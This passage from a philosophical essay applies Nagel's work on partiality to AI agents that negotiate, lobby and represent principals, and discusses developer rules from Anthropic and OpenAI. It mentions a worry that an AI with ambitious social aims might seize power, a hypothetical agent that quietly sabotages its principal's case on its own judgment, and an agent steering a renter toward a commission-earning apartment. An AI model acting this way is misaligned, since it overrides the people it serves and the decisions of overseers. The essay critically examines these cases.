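Huang and colleagues rank honesty, the law and the welfare of third parties above the principal's advantage, and they excluded cases where the principal has a legal duty to disclose. They also checked whether their models had learned to keep secrets by lying. At most 3.1% of sampled replies contained false or misleading statements, and these were about as common before training as after it.

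Both studies tested whether agents could resist an outsider, but not the conflict that worries Genasci Smith and colleagues, in which the deployer's own instructions favor a business partner. An agent might keep a renter's budget secret from landlords and still recommend the apartment that earns its deployer a commission.

### Unequal agents

If agents differ in how well they represent people, the people with better agents may gain an advantage over others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) distinguishes three ways this could happen.

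The first is availability. Some people may have no agent because they cannot afford one, do not know how to use one, or speak a language that agents handle badly. The second is quality, which includes a model's general ability, its speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and tendencies such as how aggressively it bargains. The third is quantity. A tenant with one agent can dispute one charge, while a landlord with hundreds of agents can pursue every tenant at once.

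Several limited agents may do better than a single advanced one. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, but other work suggests that the gains shrink quickly when the agents are very similar.

They think agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. Someone with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Agents can also compete directly with one another, as they did in Project Deal, so what one person gains from having the stronger agent, the other may lose. Early advantages could then accumulate. For example, parents could use better agents to find educational opportunities for their children, and people with many agents could use them to build professional networks or flood a public consultation.

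Agents could also narrow these gaps. A cheap agent that compares prices, spots misleading offers and fills in applications for public benefits would be most useful to people who cannot pay an expert. Some studies of earlier AI tools found that they helped less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues think this may not continue once agents carry out whole jobs with little human help. ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, which suggests that simple interfaces can make AI widely available, but people who can use a chatbot may still lack access to a capable agent.

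Most of this account is prediction. Project Deal measured the effect of agent quality on prices in one small market, and other experiments have measured how groups of agents perform on set tasks. None of this evidence shows that richer people have better agents or more of them, or that any advantage lasts. Sharp and colleagues describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as "largely unmeasured". They suggest researchers track the use of agents by income and place, and compare free and premium agents on the same tasks. Such data could show whether agents are widening the gap between rich and poor, or whether cheap ones are good enough for most of what people need.

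## What Nagel's doubts imply for partial AI agents

A partial AI agent puts one party first, much as a parent does. But Nagel's defense of parents' partiality depends on facts about people that may not be true of software. *Equality and Partiality* does not discuss AI, so applying its doubts to agents requires inferences that Nagel did not make.

### Whether an agent could refuse

Nagel holds that a person may reject an arrangement that demands too much of them, because they have their own life to lead. The parent who keeps some money back for piano lessons has a daughter, a limited number of years and plans that depend on the money. An AI agent that phones a company to dispute a bill has none of these, so it has no life that would go worse if a new rule made it spend ten times as long on every call.

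The rule might still demand too much of the agent's principal. Suppose a city required every renter's AI agent to reveal the most the renter would pay. The agent would lose nothing, but the renter might pay $200 more a month, and could object just as they could if they had to reveal the figure themselves. If Nagel's argument extends to agents, any complaint about the rules governing AI agents has to come from a person.

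An agent's partiality depends entirely on its principal's, so loyalty cannot justify an agent doing anything the principal may not do in person. If a renter may not lie to a landlord about owning a dog, neither may the renter's agent. Rules for agents can also be stricter than rules for people. Making renters record every conversation about an apartment would be oppressive, but a city could reasonably require their agents to keep a log of offers, as long as the renters' secrets stayed safe.

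Nagel also uses the lack of a private life to help explain why the state should be more impartial than its citizens, which may suggest that an AI agent should be impartial too. But the state acts for everyone subject to it, while an agent acts for one person who does have a private life. A renter negotiating alone may put their own interests first, and it would be odd if they lost that permission by asking software to negotiate for them.

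An AI agent might one day have claims of its own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, use Rawls's political conception of a person as someone with two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They do not think current systems have these powers or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously, so developers would probably have to build them in on purpose.

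A system like that would have something close to a personal standpoint, with aims it could weigh against other people's demands. It could also weigh those aims against its principal's demands, which might make it a less dependable agent. Sentience would matter for a different reason. Nagel thinks pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, so an agent that suffered would have a claim on others even if it had no projects.

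Until such systems exist, agents do little to resolve Nagel's first doubt. The limits on what the poor may demand and the rich may refuse come from people, not from their agents. Agents may be very good at finding terms both sides will accept, but they cannot find an acceptable arrangement if none exists. And an agent does not show that its principal's refusal is reasonable by relaying it.

### Agents and support for public institutions

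Nagel's second doubt is that people who pursue private aims all day may not support impartial institutions. An engineer who fights for a raise and then votes to tax it has to combine two conflicting attitudes. An agent that negotiates the raise for her doesn't, since it never votes. We can only guess how delegating the negotiation would affect her. It might help her combine the two attitudes, because she would spend less time persuading other people, and herself, that she is worth the money. It might also make her think less about the people on the other side, since she would no longer have to meet them.

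She is still a partial citizen, though, and her agent may strengthen only her private aims. Suppose that any household in the town can take a quarter off its $120 health tax by claiming several minor deductions. The forms take an afternoon, so almost nobody bothers, and the town raises about $120,000 and treats 100 patients. Then every household gets an agent that can file the forms in seconds. Revenue falls to $90,000 and 25 patients go without treatment, although every household obeyed the law and none wanted this.

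The tax had been protected by the inconvenience of claiming deductions. The town could abolish the deductions, or raise the tax to $160 so that each household paid $120 after deductions. But if only half the households had agents, the town would have to set the tax at about $137. Households with agents would then pay about $103, and the others the full $137.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still lead to bad results if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. They expect trading bots, for example, to follow the letter of financial regulations while exploiting the spirit of market rules. They conclude that developers cannot secure good outcomes by aligning AI systems one at a time, and that institutions need to change along with the systems. This is more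 a forecast than a finding, but the tax example shows how it could come true without any malfunction.

People could also use agents for public purposes, such as explaining a ballot measure, checking how the town spent the health tax or helping a patient apply for treatment. Much depends on what an agent does when its principal has not decided what they want. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give the example of someone who asks an AI system how to vote, has only weak views about how to think the question through and would be happy with many kinds of answer. An agent that replied by working out which party would leave its principal richer would encourage them to use politics for private ends, which is what worries Nagel. An agent that also set out how each policy would affect other people would help its principal think as a citizen and would be no less loyal.

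### Unequal agents and unequal parents

Agents can create inequality in the way parents do, through many small acts of help that are each innocent on their own. If a better agent saves its principal money, the principal can buy a still better one. This cycle could be much shorter than a generation. If a superior agent made its principal's income grow by an extra 1% a year, the principal would be about 10% ahead after ten years. In the earlier example of the two families, a lead of that size took a whole generation.

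But the case for tolerating the inequality is much weaker. Brighouse and Swift defend bedtime stories by arguing that a child needs a particular adult. A renter needs a competent agent, but it can be the same one everyone else has. The state could supply that agent to everyone who wanted it, as many states supply lawyers to defendants who cannot afford them. It could also tax or regulate premium agents without monitoring family life, because companies sell them at a known price.

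Some of the advantage of having a better agent may also disappear without any policy. In Anthropic's trading experiment, a better model helped mainly when the other side had a worse one, so the gains from a strong agent should shrink as everyone gets one. By contrast, much of what parents give their children, such as health, confidence and knowledge, is useful however well other children are doing. An agent's advantage may still persist if richer people always get new models first, or if it depends on how many agents a person can afford to run.

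Nagel's worry about families applies only partly to AI agents. Agents may rebuild inequality as parents do, perhaps faster, but to prevent this, a government would have to override far less of what makes private life valuable.

### Bargaining over a lease

A hypothetical case shows when an agent's loyalty is acceptable. A renter would pay up to $1,800 a month for an apartment, and the company that owns it would accept as little as $1,500. Each has an AI agent. City law requires landlords to disclose mold, forbids them to reject tenants because of race or religion, and bans monthly fees on top of the rent. The agents negotiate and settle on $1,700.

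The company's agent was justified in pushing the rent up without giving any weight to the renter's other expenses. The renter could have walked away, also had an agent, and was protected by laws that neither side wrote. Because institutions were already looking after the renter's basic interests, the company's agent could leave them aside, just as a parent may spend freely on a daughter when a health service is looking after the patients. The agent was still not allowed to lie about the mold, because the company isn't allowed to lie about it either.

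Now suppose the company asks the same agent to get the ban on fees repealed. If the campaign succeeds, landlords will add a $50 monthly fee to 10,000 leases in the city. Unless rents fall to compensate, renters will pay an extra $6 million a year. The agent sends the city council every study that favors repeal and none that opposes it, drafts the new law for busy officials, and answers each critic within minutes.

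Neither half of the earlier justification applies to this task. Renters can't turn down a law as they could an apartment, and the agent can't leave their interests to the rules when its task is to remove one of the rules that protect them. Under Nagel's condition on private freedom, people may concentrate on their own aims only if an acceptable framework takes care of everyone else. An agent that works to change that framework for one party's benefit therefore undermines the justification for its own partiality.

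The company may still lobby. Nagel's test gives weight to personal reasons, so a landlord may tell the council that the ban is costly and ask for its repeal. Human lobbyists and lawyers also argue for one side. A lawyer's one-sidedness is acceptable because the other side has a lawyer too and an impartial judge decides. If renters had equally capable agents, and the council knew whom each agent represented and weighed the evidence itself, the company's agent would be in much the same position as the lawyer.

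Without those conditions, an agent's loyalty lets one party control a decision that belongs to everyone. Rules on lobbying could supply them, but a tireless agent could also lobby against those rules. At some point people have to decide as citizens, considering everyone who will live under the result, and a loyal agent cannot do that for them. The same standard applies to a renter's agent that campaigns for stricter laws, though its proposal may be easier to justify to everyone.

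Bargaining and rule-making can be hard to tell apart. If the company's agent offers the same 40-page lease to 10,000 renters and refuses to change a word, the lease works much like a law. If the city had no housing laws and the renter had nowhere else to go, the agent's one-sided loyalty to the company would be hard to defend even in a single negotiation.

### What developers' rules say about third parties

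Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat people they do not represent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from people whose interests it should only give weight to. One of its cases is close to the lease: Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent that represents another. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but should not represent their interests.

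The standard of honesty is stricter than the one many people apply to themselves. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it’s interacting with", which rules out even white lies, but it may decline to share information. In the lease case, it could keep the renter's $1,800 limit secret but not claim that the renter can't pay more than $1,600.

Askell and colleagues also rank ethical conduct above helpfulness when the two conflict, though they want Claude to weigh them together and not apply the ranking mechanically. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes their comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison suits the first task in the lease case, where such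 rules already exist, but is less help with the second, which is like a client asking the contractor to get the codes repealed.

The closest guidance on that task is a passage about important social structures, which Forethought also quotes. That passage is mainly meant to keep Claude from helping to concentrate power dangerously or to undermine people's ability to think for themselves. A campaign for a $50 fee would probably fall well short of either.

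OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the company's guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's ability to act for themselves, and show care. Minimizing harm and showing care both cover third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

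It is less clear how far a principal can weaken this protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the order of authority among instructions basically unchanged. But users can now override a principle they previously could not, that the model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

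Both sets of rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Loyal agents under public rules

Ferretti's *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* applies the division of moral labor to governments and the AI industry. He argues that the principles of AI ethics should come from legitimate democratic processes, that compliance with them should be stable, and that society should put them into practice as efficiently as possible. Governments can usually do this better than companies, at least in principle. He concludes that companies should obey adequate regulation where it exists. Where it doesn't, their ethical priority should be to help governments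 create it, ahead of regulating themselves.

In the lease example, each agent can bargain loyally for its own side while the city decides what landlords must disclose and which fees they may charge. A developer would not have to work out a fair rent and train its models to seek it. Renters and landlords could both trust their agents, and anyone who disliked the rules would know which officials to complain to.

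This view fits Nagel's arrangement best, and it has the same weakness when institutions fail. Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic regulation can take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. If agents learn to exploit renters in a way no law covers, it may be little comfort to the renters that the developer's priority is to help draft one. A developer that didn't regulate itself in the meantime would be like the parent who sends $1,200 to a hopeless political campaign while a patient who needs the medicine waits.

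Ferretti's advice also faces the problem of the second task in the lease case. AI companies have a large stake in how governments regulate AI, so a company that helps write the rules may write them for its own benefit. Ferretti's democratic requirement would partly solve this problem, since it would let the company offer expertise but leave the decision to others.

### Agents that help unasked

Forethought wants AI systems to do some good for society without being told to, as well as refuse to do harm. Its human examples include a truck driver who stops at a crash and a city planner who raises concerns about flooding that nobody asked about. It calls similar tendencies in AI "proactive prosocial drives". These drives may make an agent slightly less helpful to its user, but Forethought argues that their combined benefit could be enormous once AI systems run research organizations and advise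 governments.

A renter's agent that spotted signs of a gas leak in photographs of the building could urge the renter to warn the neighbors. Warning them would take the renter almost no effort, and a human agent who said nothing would seem callous. Urging the warning is also consistent with Nagel's arrangement, which leaves individuals some duties to help in emergencies.

Forethought sees a real danger that an AI system with ambitious aims for society might seize power to achieve them. It therefore prefers virtues and simple rules, such as "proactively flag large risks", to goals that a system would pursue by any effective means. It would also rank these drives below prohibitions on deception and sabotage. It admits that if researchers caught a system with these drives misbehaving, they might find it harder to tell whether the system was pursuing power or acting on a misguided idea of the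 public good.

Companies could also use such drives to spread their own values. Forethought proposes that they instill only uncontroversial drives and publish them. It suggests asking what all users would want from AI systems in every situation, including when other people are using them. That resembles choosing from Nagel's impersonal standpoint, since each user would have to consider other people's agents, such as a landlord's, as well as their own.

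The proposal works well for gas leaks. It helps much less with the ban on fees, because landlords and renters disagree about what would be good for the city. An agent limited to uncontroversial acts has to stay out of most disputes about distribution, so it cannot make up for the unfair institutions that concern Nagel.

### Principles of justice for AI systems

A more demanding response is to apply principles of justice directly to AI systems. Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, describes a dispute between people who support this and people who think such principles apply to society's background rules. Some supporters think the most widely used models must promote equality, and some want the public to have a say in how companies train them. Opponents hold that AI developers have no such duties of justice, and that trying to take them on may even be "an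 illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". Supporters ask how else society could respond to the claims of justice that AI raises. Lechterman thinks the traditional division of labor needs at least a major upgrade.

An agent that promoted equality in every negotiation would be a poor representative. Suppose a well-paid surgeon is renting from a retired teacher who has one apartment to let. The surgeon's agent would have to push the rent up. It would also need to know about both parties' savings, debts and dependents, and its efforts might cancel out or duplicate what the tax system already does. Rawls's reason for leaving such corrections to institutions applies here too.

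The direct approach is more convincing when applied to millions of conversations taken together. Imagine that one company's model negotiates 100,000 leases and, because of a quirk of training, gives landlords $20 a month more than a rival model would. Renters lose $24 million a year, much as they would under a bad law. They cannot object that any one agent was disloyal, but they can reasonably ask who chose the model's default behavior and whether everyone had access to something better.

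That suggests, although Lechterman does not take this position, that principles of justice could apply to the market for agents as a whole while each agent remains partial within it, as each citizen may be under just institutions. These principles could cover access to agents, differences in their quality and the default behavior of widely used models. A default that settles the terms of 100,000 leases would then need a public justification, whether or not philosophers count the model as part of the basic structure.

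### The developer's judgment and public decisions

Someone has to tell an impartial agent what impartiality requires. Utilitarians, egalitarians and defenders of a guaranteed minimum all treat people as equals, but they disagree about the surgeon's rent. Ordinary people also disagree about fairness, even when they have no money at stake. A developer that trained its model to follow one of these views would apply it to millions of people who never voted for it.

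In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. It reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Mowshowitz quotes a similar warning from the new Spec, that a model which privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

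Developers still have influence over obedient agents, because training them to put their principals first affects everyone they deal with. MacAskill and Davidson compare the leading companies to an employer who chooses the personalities of the world's future workforce. They argue that competition limits this choice but leaves companies some freedom, especially over how agents behave in rare events such as a constitutional crisis, which have little effect on sales. Competition also does little for third parties, such as a renter who dislikes the landlord's agent, because they don't choose which agent the principal uses.

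MacAskill and Davidson suggest "compromise alignment", in which developers work out in advance how AI systems should behave and seek the agreement of a broad coalition of those with power. This would be more stable than leaving each company to decide alone. It would not meet Nagel's standard, because people without power can also reasonably reject an arrangement. OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the balance its new Spec strikes, but the company still makes the decision, and the public cannot replace it as voters can replace a government that sets a bad tax.

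The worry about the developer's judgment is much stronger for some impartial acts than for others. If the company's agent refuses to send the city council 5,000 letters from invented residents, the council still decides whether to keep the ban on fees, and does so with better evidence. If the agent concludes that the ban is fair and quietly weakens the company's case, it takes part of the decision away from the council, even if it is right about the ban. A developer can defend the refusal to people on both sides of the dispute, because both need to know what residents really think. The developer could defend the sabotage only by persuading the landlords that its own view of fair housing should count for more than theirs.
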